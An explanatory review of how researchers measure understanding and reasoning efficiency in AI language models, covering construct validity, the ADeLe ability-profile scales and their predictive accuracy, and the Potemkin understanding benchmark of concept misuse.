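# Measuring understanding and reasoning efficiency in AI systems, and validating the measures

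## Understanding, reasoning efficiency and what makes a measure valid

Researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems often care about properties that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a system understands its material or reasons without waste. They have to infer these properties from test scores, the consistency of answers, activity inside the network, and how much text the system writes before answering. Much of the thinking about such measures comes from psychology and education, where people have argued for about a century over what intelligence tests measure.

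Two models from 2025 show why one score is not enough. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of logic puzzles called CogniLoad. o4-mini got 76% of them right and Gemini 75%, but Gemini wrote an average of 14,416 tokens (words or pieces of words) per puzzle, while o4-mini wrote 6,232. Gemini's extra text could have been careful checking, repetition, or work on puzzles it never finished, and many of its runs did hit the length limit before they reached an answer. We can't tell from the accuracy figures what the extra text was for, or whether either model understood the puzzles.

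### How a language model arrives at an answer

Both systems are large language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings developers adjust by training it on huge amounts of text. It takes in a text as a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text, so a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds.

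Developers train some models to write out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. The trace helps because each new token depends on all the text before it, so a model can break a problem into parts, or try an approach and abandon it. Generating the trace also takes time and money. Some companies hide the trace and report only its length.

Researchers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring. For example, an item in the CogniLoad benchmark describes several people, lists a series of changes that apply only to those who meet some condition, and then asks about one person's final state. Accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right.

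Researchers cannot observe understanding directly through this procedure. A right answer may come from working through the problem, from a near-identical puzzle in the training text, or from a giveaway in the wording. Inspecting the network doesn't settle the matter, because researchers still have to work out what its billions of numbers do. Teachers can't see inside a pupil's head either, but they know a good deal about how pupils usually reach right answers. It is risky to assume that language models reach them in the same way.

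### What understanding is

Philosophers distinguish understanding from knowing separate facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a person who knows that it is raining just by looking, but has no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. On one influential view, a person who understands something grasps how its parts depend on one another, and can therefore tell what would happen if one of them were different. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an engine she has never seen, and can anticipate which changes to one part will affect the others.

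The philosopher Alison Hills holds that understanding takes more than accepting a correct explanation. She describes someone who believes, on other people's word, that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. He may have only a vague sense of how the two claims are related. Hills would not say he understands until he can draw further inferences from the connection. Other philosophers, including Kareem Khalifa, accept that understanding involves abilities but think they are no different from those involved in ordinary knowledge.

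It is less clear whether someone who understands must also be able to explain. Linda Zagzebski points out that a person who sorts chicks by sex may know the right answer without being able to give any grounds for it, but that it would be odd to claim to understand the American Civil War and be unable to explain how its elements relate to one another. Stephen Grimm thinks that people can understand things they can't articulate. If he is right, a test that asks only for explanations will miss some understanding. Such a test can also credit people with understanding they lack, since people are poor judges of their own understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that they often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are far from right.

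For machines, the most useful treatment is *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science. It centres on two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes the distance as half of gravitational acceleration times the square of the time, and gets only 76% right because it ignores air resistance. One scientist says LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding because it did better. Another says EQUATION does, because it represents how distance depends on time and the table does not. The scientists agree on every fact about the programs but disagree about whether performance *is* understanding or only evidence of it.

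Chen and colleagues call the view that performance constitutes understanding "ability-based", and the view that internal representations or algorithms constitute it "model-based". A defender of the ability-based view can also prefer EQUATION to LOOK-UP, provided that the test includes new cases, because EQUATION can produce a prediction for a time that is missing from the table and LOOK-UP can't. This is why transfer to unfamiliar problems matters so much throughout the literature.

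Both accounts have problems. A model-based account needs to specify which internal properties count, and the methods for detecting them are unreliable. It also has trouble with a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it, since most people would hesitate to say she understands the law. An ability-based account has to infer a general ability from a finite list of answers. If EQUATION does well on objects falling in a vacuum, it's a judgement call whether it understands falling objects in general or only medium-sized ones in a vacuum.

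Some people think understanding also requires a certain history or experience. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. Had it instead talked to a second Alex, whom it has never met, it would be in exactly the same internal state. The system may seem to understand only the Alex it has talked to, even though no test of its answers could distinguish the two cases. Others hold that nobody fully understands grief without having felt it. Chen and colleagues note that subjective experience has no widely accepted measure, which makes this last requirement hard to apply.

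They also argue that the question "does it understand?" must specify both the system and the subject matter. The system might be the bare model, the model with access to the internet, or the model together with the person who writes its instructions. The subject might be English syntax or word meanings. A good score for one pairing of system and subject is weak evidence about another.

Understanding also comes in degrees. On a model-based view, a physics that contains Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one that contains only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's follow from Newton's. On an ability-based view, deeper understanding means success over a broader range of cases. *Explicating objectual understanding*, a paper in the philosophy of science, describes three scales: how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory matches the facts, and how well justified the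 person is in relying on it. A person can score high on one scale and low on another. An ancient astronomer, for example, could make skilful use of an Earth-centred theory that was false. A yes-or-no verdict leaves out all of these differences, and a single number may leave out most of them.

### Three meanings of efficiency

"Efficiency" is a ratio of what comes out to what goes in, and people who write about efficient reasoning have different inputs in mind.

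In the most practical sense, reasoning efficiency means the resources a model uses per correct answer. A model that solves a problem in 500 tokens is cheaper to run than the same model solving it in 10,000. Tokens are a convenient unit because researchers can count them even when the company hides the reasoning trace. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that they are also an imperfect unit, because a token count does not measure computation, energy, waiting time or price. A large network does more arithmetic per token than a small one, so it can easily use more electricity even when it uses fewer tokens.

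Reasoning efficiency can also mean that little of the trace is wasted. Length alone can't measure this, because a long proof of a hard theorem may have no wasted lines, while a short, rambling trace may be mostly waste. Kaiser and colleagues try a crude check with a file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive text more. This detects repeated wording, but it can't establish whether a step is correct or relevant to the problem.

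The remaining meaning is speed of learning. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights for how much each task matters, his formula amounts to this:

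intelligence = average over tasks of the expected value of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information a system has before it starts the task. Experience is the new relevant information it gains during practice. Generalisation difficulty is the distance between the simplest behaviour that would have been enough during practice and the behaviour the test requires. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true", and settles on the short rule "true if above zero". The rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A learner that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right, but it would have had to remember more than practice seemed to require.

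Chollet expresses all these quantities through the length of the shortest program that does a given job. No procedure can compute that length in general, so researchers use the formula to guide test design, not to calculate values. His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is a collection of grid puzzles that assume only the kind of basic knowledge humans have from very early on. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on competing definitions of general AI, raises the concern that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class.

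Different meanings of reasoning efficiency can rank systems in opposite orders. A model that has memorised a benchmark will answer in very few tokens, with no unnecessary steps, but will learn nothing new. A model that works out an unfamiliar puzzle from two examples learns efficiently, even if it writes pages.

### What makes a measure valid

Psychologists call the property they want to measure a construct. According to Sireci and Benítez (2023) in *Evidence for Test Validation*, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the term in 1955 for an attribute that a researcher postulates and assumes to influence test performance. Reading ability is a construct, and a pupil's mark on a reading exam is an indicator, an observable quantity that stands in for it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts AI benchmarks with rulers and scales because length and weight have agreed units and reasoning has none.

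Reliability is consistency. If two teachers independently give the same essay the same grade, their marking is reliable. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term in this sense for the scoring of AI systems. A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. A thermometer on a sunny wall may give the same reading ten times in a row, but it registers the sun's heat on the wall rather than the air temperature, and repeating the reading won't correct that.

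Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading an indicator as a measure of its construct. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, use the example of a puzzle site that tells players they are smarter than most chief executives because they finished a sudoku quickly. The recorded time can be accurate, but the inference from a fast sudoku to greater intelligence lacks support. Similarly, correcting wrong answer keys and keeping test questions out of the training data make a benchmark more reliable, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that the aim is a sound estimate of a capability, and the benchmark is only a means to it. Validity also depends on use, so a reading exam may be good evidence for placing pupils in classes but poor evidence for hiring adults.

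There are several kinds of evidence that a measure is valid, and one concerns its content. An arithmetic exam with only addition problems covers too little of arithmetic, however well it is marked. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks led by Andrew Bean, treats content validity as whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of what is being measured.

Another kind concerns how the test-taker gets to the answer. A pupil who has noticed that the longest option is usually correct can pass a multiple-choice history exam without knowing much history. Conversely, Bean and colleagues point out that many AI benchmarks require answers in a particular data format, so a model that handles the format badly can look incapable of the task itself.

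A measure can also be checked against other measures. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs can be told apart. Sireci and Benítez report on 178 students who took two exams, each with a reading part and a mathematics part. Scores on the same subject correlated at 0.73 and 0.67 across the two exams, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no linear relationship. Reading scores correlated with mathematics scores at only 0.45 to 0.50. This pattern supports both kinds of validity, though the gap isn't very large. If the cross-subject correlations had also been around 0.7, it would have been hard to argue that the exams measured reading and mathematics separately rather than a general skill at exams. Another check is predictive validity, which a university entrance exam has if its marks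 predict how students do in courses they haven't yet taken.

All of this can be true within one group of test-takers but not between groups. Measurement invariance means that the same score represents the same level of the construct for everyone compared. Sireci and Benítez describe a quality-of-life survey that asked Spanish and Dutch people how important family was to them. The Spanish word *familia* includes the extended family, while the Dutch word *gezin* means only the nuclear family, so the two groups were answering different questions and their scores were not comparable.

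People and machines differ much more than Spanish and Dutch respondents do. Chollet illustrates the difference with chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can safely infer that she is intelligent. The inference fails for a chess program, because its makers may have supplied the skill directly. Law exams raise the same problem. Chen and colleagues cite a result that put GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in the top 10% on the American bar exam. They note that the score reflects no experience of legal practice and may not reflect the ability to generalise that the exam measures in human candidates.

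Researchers have responded with quite different indicators. To measure understanding, some score a system separately on each of many abilities, some check whether a model that can define a concept can also use it, and some look for organisation inside the network. To measure efficiency, some count correct answers per token and others examine the reasoning itself. Three disputes arise across these proposals. The first is whether the model or the test is at fault when a model fails a question that someone has altered. The second is what would show that an indicator measures what its makers claim. The third is whether any fixed set of indicators can stay valid, since the systems keep changing.

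## Understanding as a profile of abilities

Measuring understanding by performance means inferring what a system can do in general from a limited set of answers, and a single percentage is a poor basis for that inference. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a mid-sized model that solves nearly all the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school maths. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, the same model solves 62% of the easier part and 13% of the harder part. We would conclude that the model can or can't reason depending on whether we used GSM8K or the harder part of OlymMATH. Researchers have published both kinds of claim about language models.

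Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, use this example to argue for replacing a single total with an ability profile, which gives a separate score for each ability. On their account, the three percentages don't conflict, because the items require different amounts of reasoning, and a model with intermediate ability should pass the easy ones and fail the hard ones. If we know how much of each ability an item requires and how much the model has, we can explain a failure by identifying which ability was too low, and we can predict results on new items.

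This fits the idea that understanding comes in degrees and varies with the subject. A defender of profiles can go further. If we can say which chemistry questions a system will get right, up to what difficulty, and what it lacks when it fails, it is hard to see what the word "understands" would add. Chen and colleagues hold this ability-based view, and someone who thinks that a look-up table understands nothing will reject it however good the predictions are. But researchers can test the claim that separate abilities explain and predict success.

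### From an item's demands to a model's ability

Zhou and colleagues analyze the test items before the models. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating one kind of demand from 0 (none) to 5 or more, with a description and three examples of each level. Eleven of the rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday life.

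The other two scales are atypicality and volume. Atypicality is how unlikely the item, or something like it, is to have already appeared in books or online. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the item. These scales are included because an item can be hard, or deceptively easy, for reasons largely unrelated to the ability a tester wants to measure. Ten simple additions marked as one question are harder to get right than one addition, but they don't require more skill with numbers. A separate rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guesser fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

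A 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues gives a well-known psychology test as an example. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The item rates 0 on quantitative reasoning but may rate 4 on modelling other minds, because a reader has to keep track of Sally's false belief to say where she will look.

The levels are supposed to be absolute, meaning they don't shift when better models arrive. Roughly, an item belongs at level 3 if a sample of 1,000 people would have a better than 95% chance of including someone who gets it right. Level 4 would require a sample of 10,000 people.

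OpenAI's GPT-4o then applied the 18 rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. The rated collection is called ADeLe. Fifteen language models answered the items, with accuracy ranging from 10% for early models to 84% for OpenAI's o1.

The next step is to plot success against demand, one ability at a time. There is a complication here, because a model might fail a physics question on account of the algebra in it. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep an item for the natural-science plot only if none of its other demands is higher than its demand for natural-science knowledge. That leaves about 3,800 of the 16,108 items. They work out the share of correct answers at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve:

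P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand level, k is how steeply success falls, and a is the model's ability, the level at which it has an even chance of success. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, a is 4.3 in the natural sciences. The model therefore gets about half of the items at that level right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

In practice, Zhou and colleagues calculate the ability as the area under the curve, which is almost the same number when a model rarely fails the least demanding items. The weakest models often fail even those, and using the area avoids giving them negative scores. The researchers also add an imaginary point at level 20, where every model scores zero, and give it half of the total weight in the fit. Some of the strongest models have abilities above 5, but the ratings stop at "5 or more" and the battery has few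 items that hard, so those scores are extrapolations that depend on the imaginary point.

An ability score is less sensitive than a percentage to the mix of easy and hard items in a test. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the natural-science items right. Zhou and colleagues point out that if someone repeated the 699 hardest of those items 500 times, its accuracy would drop below 40%. Its share of correct answers at level 5, its curve and its ability of 4.3 would not change. The score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. This is an advantage over item response theory, the standard method in educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together from a whole group's results, so its estimates may change if the group does.

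The scores still depend partly on the test, though. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, because of how they select items, the curve depends on which demands tend to occur together in the battery. If the level-4 science questions also need level-4 algebra, the "science" score partly measures algebra.

### Two models with the same total

A total score can hide differences between models' abilities. In an invented example, model A has an ability of 5 in logic and 3 in medicine, and model B has the reverse. Both take a test of 50 logic puzzles, which demand level 4 in logic and level 1 in medicine, and 50 medical questions, which demand level 1 in logic and level 4 in medicine.

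We can estimate the chance of success with a simple formula that Zhou and colleagues tried. Our version uses two abilities instead of their full set of scales and leaves out guessing. For each ability, we subtract the level the item demands from the level the model has, and convert this gap into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). The chance of success is the square root of the product of the two probabilities. On a logic puzzle, model A has a gap of 5 − 4 = +1 in logic and 3 − 1 = +2 in medicine, which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88 and a combined chance of 80%.

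| | Logic puzzle | Medical question | Expected total out of 100 | New case: logic 2, medicine 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A (logic 5, medicine 3) | 80% | 51% | 66 | 34% |
| Model B (logic 3, medicine 5) | 51% | 80% | 66 | 60% |

The models have equal totals, so a league table would rank them equally. But model B is clearly the better choice for a hospital that wants help with difficult cases needing specialist knowledge and only a little logic. The profile also shows that model A would probably fail because its medical knowledge is two levels too low for these cases.

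### What the profiles explain

The same ratings can be used on benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues found that GSM8K sits at the low end of the reasoning scales, so a near-perfect score is evidence of basic reasoning only. The harder part of OlymMATH has many more items that demand level 4 than the easier part does. Level 4 is around the DeepSeek model's ability, where its curve is steepest, which would explain the fall in its score from 62% to 13%.

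Other benchmarks are hard because of demands other than reasoning. GPQA, a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, demands knowledge most, and its reasoning demands centre on level 3. Developers still often cite GPQA scores as evidence of reasoning. GPQA Diamond, the harder selection from it, has a somewhat smaller share of items at level 4 in reasoning than the full set. A model that improves on Diamond may therefore know more science rather than reason better.

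The models' profiles differ in ways that a total score would hide. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues report that knowledge scores mostly rise with model size. Models trained to write long reasoning traces do better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. Zhou and colleagues advise caution about the finding on other minds, which rests on only about 300 items.

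Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that AI can reason, "but only to a point", and presents this as the end of a long-running debate. The result does settle the part of the debate that came from comparing easy tests with hard ones, but it can't show whether a model reached a right answer by reasoning, because the curve records only success and failure.

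### How well the ratings predict

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models. Each predictor is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. It uses an item's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability to estimate the probability that the model will get the item right.

They scored the predictors by AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a random item the model got right than to a random item it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1. They tested each predictor on new items from familiar tasks, then on unseen tasks, and then on unseen benchmarks. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight given to the more accurate ones.

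| Information about the item | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

The results in the top row are good, and the predicted probabilities differ from the actual success rate on new benchmarks by only about four percentage points on average. Zhou and colleagues' preprint compares the ratings with a language model trained to predict success from the full text of each question. The language model did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, scoring 0.840, but fell to 0.692 on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours for each model on one graphics processor, while training the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. Most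 people go by a benchmark average, which assigns every item the same chance of success and so scores 0.5.

The bottom row should worry anyone who defends profiles. For that row, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The full set of ratings beats this single number by about 0.11 on familiar and new tasks, but by only about 0.05 on new benchmarks. For two of the DeepSeek reasoning models, the full set has no lead on new benchmarks. It scores 0.691 and 0.703 in the preprint, while the single difficulty rating scores 0.703 and 0.710 in the journal version.

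Most of the loss on new benchmarks comes from reasoning models. In the preprint, GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long trace first, falls from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks, while o1 falls from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to too few very hard items and too little variety in how demands are combined, and they expect a better battery to close the gap. Their explanation may be right, but it is still a hypothesis. This matters because the leading systems since then have been reasoning models much stronger than o1.

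The evidence is stronger for the demand ratings of items than for the ability profiles of models, because the random forest behind these numbers uses the ratings and a model's past results but not the 18 ability scores. The formula from the invented example does use the ability scores. Its best version, which replaces the square root with a slightly different kind of average, reaches 0.757 on the battery. That is respectable for a formula that needs no training, but its probabilities are off by about 11 percentage points on average.

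Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, appears to misreport the method's accuracy. It gives a figure of about 88% on new tasks for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, but this appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct.

### Other lists of abilities

Other groups divide abilities differently and have different ideas about what a score should mean. Google DeepMind's cognitive framework of March 2026 has ten faculties, among them attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It would score a system by comparing its results with those of a sample of people on the same tasks. A result like "better than most adults" is easier to understand than a score of 4.3, but it depends on who is in the sample and doesn't show how hard the tasks were. The framework is a proposal for testing systems, so it has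 no predictive record like that of General Scales.

The OECD designed its AI Capability Indicators for policymakers. They cover nine domains, including vision and the handling of physical objects, which the text-only ADeLe battery leaves out. Each domain has five levels, and the top level describes a system that matches people across the whole domain. Experts use the available evidence to judge which level current AI has reached. The indicators are still in beta. They describe real systems, but a judgement that AI has reached level 3 in language is too coarse to predict whether a given model will answer a given question.

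A benchmark from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) uses five capabilities, with 16 narrower operations. Researchers can run models on it and get data, which they can't do with a list of faculties alone. But Zhou and colleagues' objection to percentages in general also applies to scores on its categories. If one operation has easier items than another, 70% on the first needn't reflect more ability than 50% on the second. Separate scores for the 16 operations also aren't evidence that there are 16 separate abilities.

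Ten, nine, five and 18 could each be the right number for a different purpose. A government that wants to know which jobs AI might affect can work with nine broad domains. Someone who has to decide whether to trust a model with a particular question needs finer ones. *Scales++* (2025) reuses 16 of the general scales for another purpose, picking small sets of test items that are cheaper to run.

### Human categories and a machine rater

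Psychologists arrived at most of these categories by studying people. A language model has a very different history, so its successes and failures may not divide along the same lines. In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues drew their cognitive scales from human psychometrics, animal research and earlier work on AI. They left out human categories such as working memory and processing speed because they consider these uninformative about machines. They accept that every such list reflects a culture, and say this is partly deliberate because people must be able to understand the results.

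Their main reply is that the scales work. On the same items, they also tried Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals into levels from knowledge to evaluation, and a list that sorts items by type of use, such as summarising or looking something up. Each scored 0.659 on familiar tasks, below the single difficulty rating and well below the 0.838 for the general scales.

This is a good reply to anyone who prefers Bloom, but a weaker one to anyone who suspects that far fewer categories would be enough. The six most useful ratings score 0.742 on new benchmarks, and all 19 score 0.747. One of those six is unguessability, which isn't an ability. Zhou and colleagues answer that the most useful ratings differ between families of models, so a short list chosen for today's models might fail on the next ones. They also argue that correlated scales can still be distinct, as long as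 some items are high on one and low on the other. One statistical study found that models' scores reflect three abilities, and another found only one.

Some scales have little support so far. Among items that mainly demand spatial reasoning, higher ratings don't go with more failures, as they should at minimum if the scale measures difficulty. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the small number of such items in the benchmarks and keep the scale. That's reasonable for a first version, but a spatial score from this battery shouldn't carry much weight.

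The other worry is that a language model, GPT-4o, rates the demands. It might misjudge what an item requires, and it is also one of the 15 models under test. As a check, five people rated a sample of items and then settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the consensus at an average of 0.86, on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement. The people had agreed with one another at 0.83 before they settled on the consensus.

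Zhou and colleagues also repeated the work with other raters. DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different company, gave almost the same predictive results as GPT-4o (0.835 on familiar tasks and 0.739 on new benchmarks). A much smaller Llama model did somewhat worse, at 0.803 and 0.714. So the findings don't depend on the quirks of GPT-4o, but they could still depend on something that language models have in common, such as similar judgments about what is hard for language models.

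Human raters gave the question "What are the results of fertilization?" a 0 for knowledge of applied sciences, a scale that includes medicine, while GPT-4o gave it a 4. Presumably they disagreed about whether the question belongs to medicine or biology, rather than about how hard it is. A correlation between GPT-4o's rating errors and its own wrong answers would undermine the method. The correlation averages −0.06, which looks reassuring, but ranges from −0.35 on one scale to 0.38 on another. With about 50 human-rated items per scale, it's hard to tell how much of that spread is noise.

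Zhou and colleagues consider a rating good if people can understand it and it predicts success. They don't treat the human ratings as the truth, and they expect better language models to make better raters. They propose a second rubric to extend the scale, which would re-rate everything now at "5 or more" on levels from 5 to 10. The agreement between people and GPT-4o covers only the existing levels, so it doesn't show that either could tell a level 7 from a level 8.

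## Understanding as consistent use of a concept

An ability profile treats explaining a concept and using it as separate tasks with different demands, so a model that can do one but not the other gets one high score and one low score. Some researchers think this combination is itself evidence that the model doesn't understand the concept. In the opening example of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, where the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then asked it to fill in the last word of the third line of a short poem whose first line ended in "out", and it chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it seemed to recognise that it doesn't.

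### Why contradictions count against understanding

A concept like the haiku is a rule for sorting cases. Someone who has grasped the rule can state it, recognise examples, write new ones and repair faulty ones, using the same rule each time. If someone states the rule perfectly and then breaks it, we suspect they memorised the statement. The man in Alison Hills's charity example is in a similar position.

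On this view, a high average doesn't make up for a contradiction. A model that defines haiku correctly but misclassifies a quarter of them isn't reliably following the rule it stated, so its definition is little help in predicting what it will do next. This matters because people judge how far to trust someone partly by how well they explain things. A student who gets a clear account of the sunk cost fallacy (carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it) from a chatbot will probably assume that the chatbot can spot the fallacy in an essay.

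Contradictions also let testers find errors without an answer key. If a model writes a poem as an example of a haiku and later says that the poem is not a haiku, a tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without checking the poem.

### When an exam made for people works for a model

Mancoridis and colleagues formalize the argument, starting from ordinary exams. They think an exam can test someone's understanding of haiku with only a few of the endless possible questions because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes the middle line has eight syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so one or two well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

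They define X as the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each text in X a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, and F_l is the set that language models might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S with the following property:

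if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets all the keystone questions right must understand the concept correctly. Suppose people misunderstand "prime number" in only three ways.

| Interpretation | Is 1 prime? | Is 2 prime? | Is 15 prime? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | No | Yes | No |
| "Primes are the odd numbers" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "1 is a prime too" | Yes | Yes | No |
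| "2 is even, so it can't be prime" | No | No | No |
| A possible model | No | Yes | Yes |

The questions about 1 and 2 form a keystone because nobody with one of the three misunderstandings gets both right, and neither question is enough alone. The model in the bottom row also gets both right, but it misclassifies 15 as prime. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the villages that were supposedly all façade, and they call the question about 15 a potemkin.

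A keystone is therefore a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, though it is enough that every interpretation a model might have is one a person might have. If a model can misunderstand primes in some other way, it can pass an exam that works perfectly for people without understanding primes. This is the problem of measurement invariance in mathematical form. Exam scores would still have some predictive value, since a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another such sample. But we couldn't infer from the score that the model will use the concept correctly elsewhere.

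### Thirty-two concepts and seven models

To test whether models have such misunderstandings, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 12 literary techniques, 11 psychological biases and nine concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. They asked seven models to define each concept and judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

They then set three kinds of task. In classification, the model had to label an example as an instance or a non-instance of the concept. In generation, it had to produce an instance that met extra conditions, such as a haiku about friendship containing the word "shield". In editing, it had to turn an example into an instance or a non-instance, for example by filling a gap in a haiku. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised them. Economics PhD students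 wrote the game theory examples, and psychologists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong on concepts it has defined correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled this share. The column of wrong answers below shows the share before doubling.

| Model | Classify (potemkin rate) | Classify (wrong answers) | Generate (potemkin rate) | Edit (potemkin rate) |
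| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 29% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 25% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 28% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The main table in the final proceedings version gives the overall classification rate as 0.44. This looks like a mistake, because the seven rates in the same column average 0.55 and the appendix also gives 0.55.

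The error rate on yes-or-no questions is doubled so that random guessing, which gets half of them wrong, scores 1. If we assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, then 0.55 estimates the share of questions on which it guessed, since about half the guesses are right. The share of wrong answers is half of 0.55, not 55%. The 0.40 for generation and editing is a plain failure rate of 40%, so it shouldn't be halved or compared directly with the 0.55.

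The overall rates combine very different results. In game theory, DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9% of the examples, while Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task. On the psychological biases, Claude-3.5 made no errors in generation or editing but misclassified about 31% of the posts. The overall rate for editing depends mostly on game theory, which accounted for 630 of the 791 edits. Many of the differences between models in the table are too small to be reliable, given standard errors of about 0.05 for classification and 0.09 for generation.

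These models date from 2024 and early 2025. No one seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on 2026 models, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

### Letting a model examine itself

A model could fail these tasks because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or because it has no stable idea of it. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed the model its own example and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the second answer contradicts the first, so 0 means no contradictions and 1 is the score expected from random answers.

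The overall score was 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude-3.5 scored 0.62, so each contradicted itself nearly a third of the time. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored 0.04 and 0.02. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models hold conflicting notions of the same concept. This is plausible for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself and still misclassified 24% of the examples in the main benchmark. Either its mistakes are consistent, or it writes simple examples that are easy to recognise later.

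The other automated procedure starts from MMLU, a large benchmark of exam-style questions in many subjects. When a model gets a question right, it has to write five more questions on the same concept, answer them, and then write a slightly wrong version of each answer. The same model then grades the answers in a new query. It should accept its original answers and reject the altered ones, and each failure to do so counts as a potemkin.

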